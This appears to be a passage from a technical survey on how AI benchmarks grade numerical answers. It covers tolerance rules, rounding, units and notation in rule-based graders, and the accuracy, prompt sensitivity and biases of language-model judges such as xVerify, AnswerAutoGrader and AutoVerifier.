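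Xin tested graders by rewriting 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. This meant no one had to judge which answers were correct. Four grader set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With its default LaTeX setting, Math-Verify accepted 79.9%, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its failures. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals.

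The grader that tolerates a 0.01% difference returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted the rest. It never returned a verdict on sets or unreduced fractions.

These percentages show that a score can depend heavily on the grader's settings, which, Xin notes, papers almost never report. They don't translate directly into lost benchmark points, because some kinds of rewrite are more common than others in real responses.

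Some studies instead give the share of rejected responses that were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that found a share of 38.5%. *TinyV* (2025) examined wrongly rejected answers in the training collection Big-Math-RL-Verified and found a rate above 50% for one source of problems. Differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes.

The share of rejections that are grader errors depends on both the grader and the model's ability. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and all wrong ones. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the grader rejects 25 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, so 5% of the rejections are mistakes. If a better model gets 900 right, the grader rejects 45 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 31% are mistakes. No model can score above 95% on average with this grader.

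The error rate can also rise as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected more correct answers from stronger models. They attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues shows how large the effect can become for a strong model. They took 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and examined those on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Of the 56 such questions on PHYBench, the model had answered 40 correctly, 13 were defective or had a defective reference answer, and the model was wrong on three. On PRISM-Physics, which also uses a rule-based grader, 48 of 74 cases were grader errors and none was a model error. On UGPhysics, which combines rules with a model judge, only three of 22 cases were grader errors.

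## Rounding, tolerance and units

An exact match works for integers and formulas but is too strict for most decimal answers, because two correct calculations can differ in their last digits. Graders therefore accept any answer within a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct. The tolerance needs to be wide enough to include correctly calculated answers but narrow enough to exclude those reached by wrong methods. Graders also have to account for units, since 1.2 kilojoules and 1,200 joules are the same energy.

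### Absolute and relative tolerance

Call the response a and the reference answer r. An absolute tolerance t accepts the response if

|a − r| ≤ t,

and a relative tolerance s accepts it if

|a − r| ≤ s|r|.

WeBWorK, an online homework system for mathematics courses, supports both absolute and relative tolerances. In an example from WeBWorK's *Numerical Tolerance*, the correct answer is 17 and the tolerance is 0.01. Answers between 16.99 and 17.01 pass if the tolerance is absolute, and answers between 16.83 and 17.17 pass if it is relative.

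A relative tolerance is equally strict at every scale, which suits physics and chemistry, where quantities span dozens of powers of ten. In STACK, another assessment system, the *NumRelative* answer test has a default tolerance of 5%. In STACK's published test results, 1.05 × 10³³ passes as an answer for 10³³ and 1.06 × 10³³ fails, and the results are the same at 10⁻³³.

A relative tolerance fails when the reference answer is zero. The allowed gap is then zero too, so a response of 10⁻¹⁶, left over from a rounding error, counts as wrong. Rounding error can also cause failures when the answer is small but not zero. The formulas √(x² + 1) − x and 1/(√(x² + 1) + x) are the same function, and its value at x = 10⁷ is 5.00 × 10⁻⁸. The first formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so ordinary computer arithmetic gives 5.03 × 10⁻⁸. This 0.6% error fails a 0.1% tolerance. According to WeBWorK's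 *Context flags*, the software switches to an absolute tolerance when either the reference answer or the response is closer to zero than a set level.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a 5% relative tolerance, but accepts anything between −0.05 and 0.05 if the reference answer is zero. The strictness of this fixed range depends on the unit. If the correct length were zero, an answer of four centimetres would be accepted in metres (0.04) but rejected in centimetres (4).

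An absolute tolerance fails for very small quantities. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 350 chemistry calculations, includes a question with the reference answer 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, about 1,000 times too large. The two numbers differ by less than 10⁻²³, so an absolute tolerance of one millionth would accept this response, as well as an answer of 0.

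Many programs add the two tolerances and accept a response if

|a − r| ≤ t + s|r|.

The isclose function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, has a default absolute tolerance t of 10⁻⁸ and a default relative tolerance s of 10⁻⁵. The relative tolerance matters most for large numbers and the absolute tolerance for numbers near zero. The default t can be too large for very small answers. For example, the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. The default t is about 150 times as large, so isclose accepts 0 as a match. It also accepts 6.67 × 10⁻⁹, which is 100 times too large. Setting t to 0 solves the problem for any reference answer other than zero.

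These formulas scale the tolerance by the reference answer, so swapping the submitted and reference answers can change the verdict. With a 5% relative tolerance, 95.1 passes if the reference answer is 100, but 100 fails if the reference answer is 95.1. TorchLean's *Tolerance*, part of a library for the proof language Lean, avoids this by scaling the tolerance by the larger of the two numbers.

The accepted range doesn't have to be symmetric. UBC Wiki's *Numeric Tolerance*, a template for WeBWorK authors, includes a rule that accepts answers from 10% below the correct value to 20% above it. The learning platform Moodle has a geometric tolerance, which sets the limits by ratio. In the code printed in Moodle's *Question Engine 2:Numerical tolerances*, a setting of 1 accepts answers from half the correct value to double it. This suits rough estimates better than a relative tolerance of 100%,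 which would accept an answer of 0.

### Choosing the tolerance from the problem

A good tolerance is wide enough to include the answer from every sound calculation and narrow enough to exclude answers produced by likely mistakes. Both limits depend on the question.

Suppose the answer is 1.0234 − 1.0187 = 0.0047. A solver who first rounds both numbers to four figures gets 1.023 − 1.019 = 0.004, which is 15% too low. A 5% tolerance rejects this answer although the method is sound. The rounding changed each input by less than 0.04%, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnified the error several hundred times. Widening the tolerance to 15% would mean accepting many wrong answers, so the writer should tell solvers to keep all the digits.

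Even if a solver keeps every digit during the calculation, the data may limit the precision of the answer. If 1.0234 and 1.0187 are measurements rounded to four decimal places, each can be off by up to 0.00005, so their difference, 0.0047, can be off by up to 0.0001, or about 2%. A 1% tolerance would therefore require more precision than the data provide.

Powers and exponentials also magnify small differences. If a solver calculates an energy from mc² using 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second for the speed of light, instead of 299,792,458, the speed is 0.07% too high. The formula squares the speed, so the energy is 0.14% too high and falls outside a 0.1% tolerance.

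Rounding a constant can cause a much larger error when the constant appears in an exponent. The rate of a chemical reaction, for example, is often proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, T the temperature and R the gas constant. With E = 100 kilojoules per mole and T = 298 kelvin, the exponent is about −40. Using R = 8.31 instead of 8.314 changes R by only 0.05%, but it changes the rate about 40 times as much, by 1.9%. The resulting answer would fail a 1% tolerance. The question writer can avoid this by stating the value of R in the question.

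For CritPt, Zhu and colleagues had physicists set the accepted range for each numerical answer that isn't exact. The physicists made the ranges generous and accounted for how sensitive each problem is to physical and numerical approximations.

A generous tolerance is harmful in the string question. The shortcut of dividing the count for numbered positions, L(n), by n ignores repeating patterns. It is clearly wrong for short strings, but its relative error shrinks quickly as the strings get longer:

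| Length n | Correct count | Shortcut L(n)/n | Relative error | Rules that accept the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 | 26.8 | 13% | None of these |
| 20 | 766 | 756.4 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 30 | 62,075 | 62,016.6 | 0.09% | 5%, 1%, 0.1% |
| 60 | 57,690,911,721 | 57,690,880,133.4 | 0.000055% | 5%, 1%, 0.1%, one in a million |

At length 60, the shortcut undercounts the arrangements by more than 31,000, but its relative error is only 5.5 parts in ten million. Graders should therefore allow no tolerance for counts.

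A wide tolerance also makes decimals easier to guess. Suppose a solver knows only that the answer is between 1 and 10 and is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. Under a 5% rule, 23 well-spaced guesses cover the whole range, so a single guess has about a 4% chance of being right. Under a 1% rule, it takes 115 guesses, and the chance falls to 0.9%. FrontierMath limits the chance of guessing correctly to 1%, which would rule out a 5% tolerance when the answer's order of magnitude is easy to estimate.

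A question writer can find a suitable tolerance by experiment. They first solve the problem with every reasonable choice of constants and rounding, and note how far the correct answers fall from the reference answer. They then repeat the calculation with the most likely mistakes to see how close a wrong answer can get. The tolerance should lie between these two distances. If some correct answers are further from the reference answer than the closest wrong one, no tolerance will work and the question has to change.

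Asking for a different quantity can sometimes keep a tolerance from accepting a wrong answer. In CritPt's public challenge, the formula for the fidelity of a quantum state gives 0.999934 at an error rate of p = 0.01. A response of 0.9999 is off by only 0.0034%, so almost any tolerance would accept it. But the infidelity, which is one minus the fidelity, would then be 0.0001 instead of 0.000066, about 50% too high. If the question asked for the infidelity, even a 5% tolerance would reject the mistake. CritPt avoids the problem by asking for the whole formula.

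### Decimal places, significant figures and ties

A question that asks for three decimal places specifies how to write the answer but not how close it must be, so the grader still needs a tolerance. Rounding to three decimal places changes a number by at most 0.0005, whatever its size. Rounding to significant figures, which exclude leading zeros, is more like a relative tolerance, but one that varies with the number. Rounding to three significant figures can change a number just above 1 by 0.5%, but a number just below 10 by only 0.05%.

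A written number doesn't always show how many significant figures it has. According to STACK's *Numerical answer tests*, 0.0010 has two and 1.00 × 10³ has three, but 100 may have one, two or three. This ambiguity affects any grading rule that takes its precision from the way the reference answer is written. *SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions, used such a rule, requiring responses to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer were a population of 120,000, the grader would have to decide whether to accept 123,000. The revised version, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), replaces this rule with an accepted range written into each reference answer. The width of the range depends on the question, and identifiers and codes have a separate category in which near matches don't count.

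STACK can check written precision and accuracy separately. An author can require four significant figures but only three correct ones, so a mistake in the last digit is allowed. Another test requires trailing zeros, so 12.3 fails if the question asks for two decimal places and the answer is 12.30. The standard test can give odd results near a power of ten. In STACK's example with two significant figures, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10 all pass, but 10.1 fails because it has three figures.

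These tests are useful in a laboratory course, where students have to learn to report precision properly. On a benchmark of mathematical or scientific reasoning, a model shouldn't lose the point for omitting a trailing zero. Some answer formats can't preserve trailing zeros. A Python function that returns 12.30 returns the same number as one that returns 12.3, so a grader that receives the number can't tell which one the model wrote.

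WeBWorK also has a mode based on digits. The example in its *Number of Digits and Tolerance in Answers* checks three digits of π, with separate settings for truncation and for extra digits. Truncation cuts digits off without rounding, so 2/3 becomes 0.666 rather than 0.667.

Some answers lie exactly halfway between two rounded values. To two decimal places, 0.125 becomes 0.13 if halves always round up, but 0.12 under bankers' rounding, which rounds halves to the even digit. STACK's *Numerical rounding* explains that Maxima, the algebra program STACK runs on, uses bankers' rounding, while STACK's own function for significant figures rounds halves up. Python's round function also uses bankers' rounding, but it rounds the stored binary value, which for 2.675 is slightly below 2.675, so the result is 2.67.

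If the exact answer is 0.125, a grader that compares rounded text will accept only one of 0.12 and 0.13. WeBWorK excludes the ends of a tolerance range, so, as UBC Wiki notes, a tolerance of 0.5 around 42 rejects both 41.5 and 42.5. An absolute tolerance of 0.005 around 0.125 would likewise reject both 0.12 and 0.13, so the question writer needs a slightly larger one, such as 0.006, to accept both. Moodle adds a tiny amount to every tolerance because numbers that look equal can otherwise fail the comparison.

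The reference answer may contain a rounding error. For example, 2.446 rounds to 2.4 at one decimal place, but someone who first rounds it to 2.45 and then rounds again gets 2.5. In the SymPyBench problem about an electric winch, the formula gives 0.304 ohms, but the stated answer is 0.31. A model that answers 0.304 is about 2% off and would fail a 1% tolerance.

Benchmark makers can prevent such errors by storing the unrounded reference answer. STACK recommends calculating with exact fractions and converting to a decimal only at the end, since even simple decimals can be slightly inaccurate in binary. In Maxima, for instance, 452 − 4.52 × 10² isn't zero.

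### Marking answers with units

The simplest way to handle units is to specify one in the question. CritPt's problems state all physical units and conventions. For QCBench, Xie and colleagues add the required unit to the prompt and tell the model to put only the number in the answer box and the unit just after the box. The grader then compares two numbers, but a model that answers in joules when the prompt asks for kilojoules will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

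Some graders delete units before comparing answers. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training language models, does this for the competition problems in MATH, and also deletes degree and currency signs. This is reasonable when the question makes the unit clear. Otherwise, if the correct answer is 5 metres, the grader would wrongly accept 5 centimetres and wrongly reject 500 centimetres.

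A better grader converts before it compares. STACK's *Scientific Units* describes how STACK does this:

1. It splits each answer into a number and a unit.
2. If the units match, it compares the numbers.
3. If they don't, it converts both answers to SI base units, such as metres and kilograms, and compares again.

STACK keeps the number and the unit as a pair because multiplying them would turn both zero metres and zero seconds into a plain 0. In the published verdicts for STACK's *UnitsAbsolute*, responses of 0 metres and a bare 0 both fail when the correct answer is 0 metres per second.

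For most units, conversion doesn't affect a relative tolerance, since both sides of the comparison are multiplied by the same factor. An absolute tolerance needs a unit. In one of STACK's examples, the correct answer is −123 kilojoules and the tolerance is 5 kilojoules. A response of −123,006 joules passes, and −129,006 joules fails. If the author enters the tolerance as 5 joules, STACK reports an error, because the tolerance must have the same unit as the correct answer. Without this check, the mistake would make the question 1,000 times stricter.

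The author also has to decide whether to accept equivalent units. STACK has one family of tests that converts units and another that requires the author's unit. The homework system WebAssign always accepts equivalents, such as 5,280 feet for 1 mile. For questions that need a specific unit, WebAssign's *Require Units in Numerical Questions* suggests asking for the number and the unit in separate parts. Marking the parts separately also shows which one was wrong.

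Benchmarks can treat other labels in the same way. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests how well models find statistical signals in tables, sometimes asks for both a column and a value. A response with the correct column but the wrong value gets a "partial" grade, which helps diagnose the mistake but doesn't count towards accuracy.

In teaching systems, students can correct the format of an answer before the software marks it. If a student types "mhz", STACK prompts them to clarify whether they mean MHz (megahertz) or mHz (millihertz), which differ by a factor of a billion. Most benchmarks lack this step and usually get only one response, so the grader has to either guess the meaning or reject the answer.

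Conversion factors need enough digits as well. The table in WeBWorK's *Units* gives one atmosphere as 1.01 × 10⁵ pascals, but the exact value is 101,325. Software that used the printed factor would be off by 0.3%, so an answer of "1 atm" would be marked wrong under WeBWorK's default tolerance of 0.1% if the correct answer was 101,325 pascals.

### Percentages, temperatures and notation

If a question asks for a percentage and the reference answer is 12, a model might write 12, 12% or 0.12. A grader that deletes percent signs accepts the first two. If the reference answer is 0.12 instead, the same grader rejects "12%", although it is correct. A grader that ignored all factors of 100 would avoid this error but make a worse one, because it would accept 50% when the correct defect rate is 0.5%. It is safer to state the scale in the question, for example by saying that one half should be written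 as 50.

Tolerances for percentages can be ambiguous too. For an efficiency of 40%, a relative tolerance of 5% accepts answers from 38% to 42%, while a tolerance of 5 percentage points accepts 35% to 45%.

Unlike most unit conversions, converting between Celsius and kelvin changes which answers a relative tolerance accepts, because the two scales have different zero points. If the reference answer is 25 °C (298.15 K) and the tolerance is 5%, a grader working in Celsius accepts answers from 23.75 to 26.25 °C, while one that converts to kelvin first accepts answers from about 10 to 40 °C. An absolute tolerance of one degree would avoid this, since a degree is the same size on both scales.

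Temperature differences need separate treatment from temperature readings. A rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 kelvin, but a converter that treats it as a reading turns it into 283.15 kelvin. The environmental science study converts between Celsius and Kelvin automatically, whereas WeBWorK's unit table lists Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin without conversions between them.

The sign of an answer can also depend on a convention. One QCBench question asks for a free energy difference linked to splitting a protein pair. The reference answer is 34.2, and xAI's Grok 4 answered −34.2. xVerify, a language model that Xie and colleagues used as a second grader, accepted this. They defend the verdict by arguing that the two values can be chemically equivalent. That is true only if the question leaves the direction of the reaction open, since reversing the reaction reverses the sign. The environmental science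 study handles such cases in advance by storing several accepted values where more than one sign or convention is legitimate.

Some graders can't process an answer's notation, so they reject a correct value before applying the tolerance. Xin tested four grader set-ups on the same values written in different forms. The share of answers in scientific notation that each set-up accepted ranged from none to all. A grader that mainly compares text rejected 25% of the answers in which a fraction had been changed to a decimal or a decimal to a fraction. Xin doesn't count the failures on scientific notation as defects, because each grader worked as designed. Yosef and colleagues propose using a language model instead of symbolic rules to compare answers, so that notation doesn't cause such failures.

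### How benchmark rules differ

The rules in current benchmarks and studies range from very strict to very loose:

| Source | Questions | Rule for numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Research-level physics (CritPt) | Range set by the physicist; 12 significant digits for exact results |
| Xie and colleagues | Chemistry (QCBench) | By default, takes the number of decimal places into account; in a simpler mode, a relative error of one in a million |
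| Shalyt and colleagues | Symbolic mathematics (ASyMOB) | Relative difference below 0.002% at random values |
| *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* | Environmental science | 5% relative; 0.05 absolute if the reference answer is zero |
| *SleuthBench* | Statistics in tables | 5% relative |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Short factual questions | Accepted range written into each reference answer |

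A 5% tolerance is 50,000 times as wide as one part in a million. The subject matter justifies part of the difference. ASyMOB compares formulas that should agree exactly, whereas many chemistry answers come from textbooks that round to three significant figures. If a textbook gives 34.2, the unrounded value could be between 34.15 and 34.25. A model that answers 34.18 may be right, but it would fail a one-in-a-million rule. This is presumably why Xie and colleagues normally consider the number of decimal places.

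Software can also apply a default tolerance that nobody chose for the question. STACK's default is 5% and WeBWorK's is 0.1%. Jordan reported in a WeBWorK forum post, *Is default tolerance set correctly in pg/lib/Value.pm?*, that the 0.1% default applied only if the question's code explicitly loaded the standard settings for numbers. Otherwise the tolerance was 0.01%.

### Rescoring the same models

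Xie and colleagues measured how much the tolerance matters by rescoring 24 models on QCBench at a range of relative tolerances. The scores rose sharply between the strictest and the loosest setting:

| Model | Strict tolerance | Loosest tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | about 38% | about 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 33% | about 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 17% | about 43% |

The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, so it depends less on the tolerance than the scores do. It is harder to say which score is most accurate, because the extra points may come from sound calculations with different rounding, from wrong methods that happened to land near the answer, or from both. Someone would have to read the solutions that pass only under the looser rule to tell these cases apart.

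Xie and colleagues also compared their default rule with xVerify. Several strong models scored higher under xVerify, with Grok 4 rising from 43.3% to 46.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 38.4% to 42.7%. The two graders may simply mark the same responses differently, as they did with the sign of the free energy. Xie and colleagues instead interpret the gains as a sign that these models can correct themselves, but xVerify marks a finished response, which the model has no opportunity to correct.

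The environmental science study justified its tolerance by regrading the stored answers at other tolerances. The 5% tolerance lay on a plateau, where moderate changes hardly affect the scores because few responses fall near the limit. The exact choice therefore matters little, but wrong answers can still fall well inside the limit, like the one produced by the shortcut in the string question.

Rankings can be less stable when a language model applies the tolerance. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulations and had the same small model, phi4-mini, judge the answers three times, changing only the instruction about rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked second when the judge required exact numbers, fourth with a tolerance of 0.1% and seventh with 1%.

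A second scoring method, which used the judge to supplement strict matching, kept the model in first or second place throughout, but the model's score fell from 98.77% with exact numbers to 98.28% with a 0.1% tolerance and 98.03% with a 1% tolerance. A fixed numerical rule could not produce this drop, because every answer within 0.1% of the reference answer is also within 1%. The judge's verdicts on some answers must have changed for reasons other than their distance from the reference answer.

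## Using a language model to judge numerical answers

A language model can find the final answer in a response and compare it with the reference answer. It handles almost any notation, so it avoids many of the wrong rejections that rule-based graders make. But its judgments depend on the prompt and the model used, and it may accept an answer that a simple equality test would reject.

### What the judge receives

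A judge usually gets the question, the reference answer and the response. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the judge's work into two steps. The judge picks the final answer from the candidates in the response, then decides whether it is equivalent to the reference answer.

The judge's prompt should include the question, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on it. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a response of 1 + 3.14 when the reference answer is 1 + π. This is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, but acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded π. In another of the paper's examples, the reference answer is 6.79 Nm and the response is 6.79. Omitting the unit is acceptable because the question asks for the torque in newton metres. Some prompts leave out the question, such as one for science olympiad problems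 in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). It contains only the two answers, which would not be enough to settle either example.

Papers also differ in how much of the response they give the judge. *StudyBench* (2026) gives its physics judge the model's full solution, the extracted answer and the official worked solution. For questions from Humanity's Last Exam, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the judge only the last 1,500 characters of the response. This takes less compute and hides most of the derivation, but the judge will miss an answer that comes before a long closing remark.

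### Comparing without solving

The judge prompt for Humanity's Last Exam forbids solving the problem or arguing for a different answer, and *CorpusQA* (2026) also tells its judge not to attempt the problem. This ban makes sense because a judge can be much weaker than the models it marks. Phan and colleagues used o3-mini as the judge, which answered only 13.4% of the text-only questions correctly. If it had marked responses against its own solutions, it would have rejected most of the correct ones.

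Comparing answers can still take some mathematics. In one example from Phan and colleagues, the reference answer is cos(x)/(2(1 + cos x)) with x = π/n, and the response is cot(x)/(2 cot(x/2)). The judge used the identity cot(x/2) = (1 + cos x)/sin x, which turns the response into

(cos x/sin x) × sin x/(2(1 + cos x)).

The two sines cancel, leaving the reference answer, so the judge accepted the response. It didn't need to know what the question was about.

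The prompt requires four items from the judge: the extracted final answer (or "None"), an explanation of any meaningful difference from the reference answer, a yes or no, and the tested model's stated confidence. The judge should answer yes if the answers match or the response is "within a small margin of error for numerical problems", and no if there is any other inconsistency or ambiguity.

The margin allows for rounded decimals, such as 0.333 for a reference answer of 0.33. However, the prompt doesn't define "small" or exempt whole numbers, so a judge could reasonably accept the faulty shortcut's answer to the string question at length 60, which is off by less than one part in a million.

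Other prompts give more specific rules, but these can still accept inaccurate answers. The science olympiad prompt accepts a number that matches the reference answer after rounding to one decimal place, such as 6.7 for 6.69. If the reference answer were 0.14, this rule would accept 0.1, which is 29% too low. *SimpleQA Verified* includes the accepted range in each reference answer and requires an exact match for counts of up to 50.

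The judge can also affect which questions enter a benchmark. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for the difficulty filter and o3-mini for the published scores. If GPT-4o marked a correct response wrong, the question could pass the filter, and o3-mini could later accept the same answer. Some of the models' points on the finished benchmark may therefore come from the change of judge.

### AnswerAutoGrader and human graders

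AnswerAutoGrader, the judge for IMO-AnswerBench, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt. It gets the problem, the full solution and the reference answer, but must grade only the final answer. The prompt includes examples of equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and a rule that the order of a set's elements doesn't matter. Incomplete answers and solutions without a clear final answer get no credit.

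Before giving a verdict, the judge must write down both answers and compare them. It must "actively try to prove they are the same" before it rejects a response. This instruction guards against rejecting equivalent answers, the typical failure of rule-based graders.

Luong and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts on 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3:

| Human verdict | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
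|---|---|---|
| Correct (525 solutions) | 517 | 8 |
| Wrong (275 solutions) | 1 | 274 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 791 of the 800 solutions, or 98.9%. Luong and colleagues describe this figure as the accuracy on correct answers, but their table gives 98.5% for those. The average score is 64.8% under the judge's verdicts and 65.6% under the experts'. The observed rate of false acceptances is 0.4%, but it rests on a single case, and a true rate of 2% would also be compatible with the data.

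At these error rates, the judge lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. A model that gets 90% of the questions right would lose about 1.3 percentage points, while one that gets 20% right would lose almost nothing, because the few false acceptances would offset the false rejections.

### Free-form answers or scripts

Luong and colleagues object to benchmarks such as FrontierMath that accept only numbers or objects that SymPy can read. They argue that this restricts which problems a benchmark can include and lets small formatting errors affect the score. Their judge needs no special rule to recognise the same set written in two ways.

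CritPt's scripts have an advantage over a general-purpose judge because a specialist has already set the accepted range and test cases for each problem, whereas the judge would have to work out such limits itself. CritPt also accepts Python functions as answers, which partly addresses the objection about scope. The objection about formatting still applies, because a model can lose the point by miscopying its formula into the template.

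The two approaches differ less in practice than in the arguments for them, because Luong and colleagues also rewrote many problems to make their answers easier to check. In one original problem, the task was to find all whole numbers m ≥ 2 with a certain property, and the answer was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". In the new version, the task is to count such numbers up to 2,000. There are 999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2, so the answer is 1,009, which a program can check exactly. The judge is more useful for answers such as "P(x) = −1, P(x) = x + 1", a list of all functions that satisfy an equation.

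### Tests on harder comparisons

AnswerAutoGrader's 98.9% figure comes from one kind of problem and two models. Other researchers have built test sets for judges, in which human annotators decide whether each response matches the reference answer.

Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models on 24 benchmarks and used some of them to train small judge models, called xVerify. They generated three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer so the judges would learn to recognise them. GPT-4o labelled the data twice, and people checked every label in the test sets. All the xVerify models were more than 95% accurate on these tests, which included multiple-choice and classification questions as well as mathematics.

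xVerify did less well on other researchers' tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, had experts label responses by one model, QwQ-32B, to nearly 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The results for two judges that read the full responses were:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Correct mathematics answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
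| xVerify-8B-I | 90.1% | 85.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model | 91.1% | 93.7% | 80.1% |

The two judges have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Li and colleagues report that 45% of the responses are correct. If so, xVerify accepted about 6% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-14B about 11%, and the responses would score about 42% with xVerify and 48% with Qwen3-14B. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it makes scores too low or too high.

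Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the comparisons harder in *SCI-Verifier*. Their test set, SCI-VerifyBench, has 500 items in each of five areas, including mathematics and physics. In each area, 350 items are real responses and 150 contain reference answers rewritten in another form, for example by factoring a formula. The researchers favoured items on which language models disagreed with one another or with human experts, and kept only items on which the experts agreed.

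GPT-5 was 84.9% accurate on this set, but only 74.6% in physics. On the rewritten answers alone, it scored below 50% in both mathematics and physics. Even a strong model can therefore fail to recognise equal formulas when the algebra is difficult. Its error rate on ordinary responses should be lower, because they contain far fewer difficult cases.

Zheng and colleagues also trained two judges. The larger one, SCI-Verifier-8B, is still a small model, but it scored 86.3%, slightly better than GPT-5. Part of this lead may come from training on data produced in the same way as the test. But on two test sets by other researchers, SCI-Verifier-8B roughly matched GPT-5 on one and beat it by about one point on the other. It writes a short analysis before its verdict, and versions trained to give the verdict immediately did much worse.

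### Code first, then a judge

AutoVerifier combines both kinds of grader. Small pieces of code check each response first, and each piece can return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". A language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, judges the response only if every piece of code abstains. For the torque example, the code accepts 6.79 only if the question specifies the unit and the response contains a single final number. If the response contains several final numbers, the code abstains.

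Zhao and colleagues used AI agents to write the code, based on the judge's mistakes. They ran the judge on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped the recurring errors. For each group, the agents proposed a rule and examples that it should and shouldn't cover. A rule entered the code only if it caused no errors when the researchers reran it on all the examples. Patterns that required judgment went into the language model's prompt instead.

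They then froze the code and the prompt and tested the system on 8,295 items from four test sets, including SCI-VerifyBench. The code decided 2,665 items, which reduced model calls by 32%. All of its verdicts matched the human labels, and 149 of them corrected mistakes that the language model alone would have made. Average accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.1%.

Simpler rules did not work as well. With only generic checks, such as exact matching and numerical equality, the code decided 502 items and turned 15 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Choosing carefully when the code should abstain therefore matters more than having some rules at the start.

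Building the hybrid used almost seven billion tokens, worth about $5,100 at GPT-5.5 prices. If each avoided call to the judge saves a tenth of a cent, the system has to grade about 16 million responses to recover this cost. For a smaller benchmark, the better reasons to use the hybrid are its accuracy and that people can read and edit its rules.

Of 80 remaining disagreements with the human labels, the paper attributes 27 to the grader and 53 to ambiguous questions, several valid answers or doubtful labels. An accuracy of 93% on such tests may therefore be closer to the achievable limit than it appears.

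### How judges go wrong

If the prompt allows a numerical margin, the judge may accept a wrong integer that is close to the reference answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, compared a GPT-5 judge with exact rules on 70,431 responses to questions with integer answers. They agreed on 99.31%. In 351 cases only the judge accepted the response, and in 132 only the rules did. The paper concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency either way, but it was more lenient in 73% of the disagreements. Some of the 351 may be correct answers that the rules failed to extract, rather than wrong answers that the judge accepted. A more direct test would be to add 1 to each reference answer, submit the result as a response and count how many the judge accepts.

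A judge that reads the full response may accept a wrong final answer because the derivation is convincing. Suppose a solution correctly derives 57,690,911,721 but ends with 57,690,911,712. *StudyBench* tells its judge to reject this response, and Li and colleagues' annotators followed the same rule. In their tests, xVerify-9B-C was 91.0% accurate when it read full responses and 89.1% when it saw only the boxed answers, so the extra text helped on balance. But the responses were ordinary model output. A fairer test of persuasion would pair the same wrong answer with a confident derivation, a hesitant one and none.

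A judge might also favour strong models or its own developer's models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* uses each tested model as its own judge and lists this as a limitation. AnswerAutoGrader is built on a Gemini model, and a Gemini model leads its ranking. The comparison with human experts combines solutions by Gemini and o3, so it can't show whether the judge treated them differently. But the judge accepted only one wrong answer out of 275, so favouritism could explain Gemini Deep Think's lead of 6.9 percentage points over Grok 4 only if the judge made far more mistakes on these models than on the two in the comparison. *SciEGQA* (2025) uses judges from five model families to reduce the influence of any one family, though this helps less if all five judges fail on the same difficult formulas.

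Verdicts can also change between runs. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini, may give different verdicts on the same response because, according to Phan and colleagues, it runs only at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps its output partly random. On a large benchmark, such changes mostly cancel out. If 25 of 2,500 verdicts were equally likely to go either way, the score would typically vary by only 0.1 percentage points. But on a benchmark of 70 questions, a single changed verdict moves the score by 1.4 points.

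Rewording the prompt can have a larger effect. Zheng and colleagues replaced their own judge prompt with a modified version of xVerify's and tested several judges on VerifyBench-Hard, which is unrelated to Li and colleagues' benchmark despite the name. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct fell from 88.7% to 75.4%, while SCI-Verifier-8B lost less than one point. Published results for the same judge can also differ. On SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues report 78.0% for CompassVerifier-32B, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 86.2%. A benchmark's scores should therefore be published with the exact judge model, prompt and settings.

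Finally, a judge that follows its instructions will grade against the reference answer even when that answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

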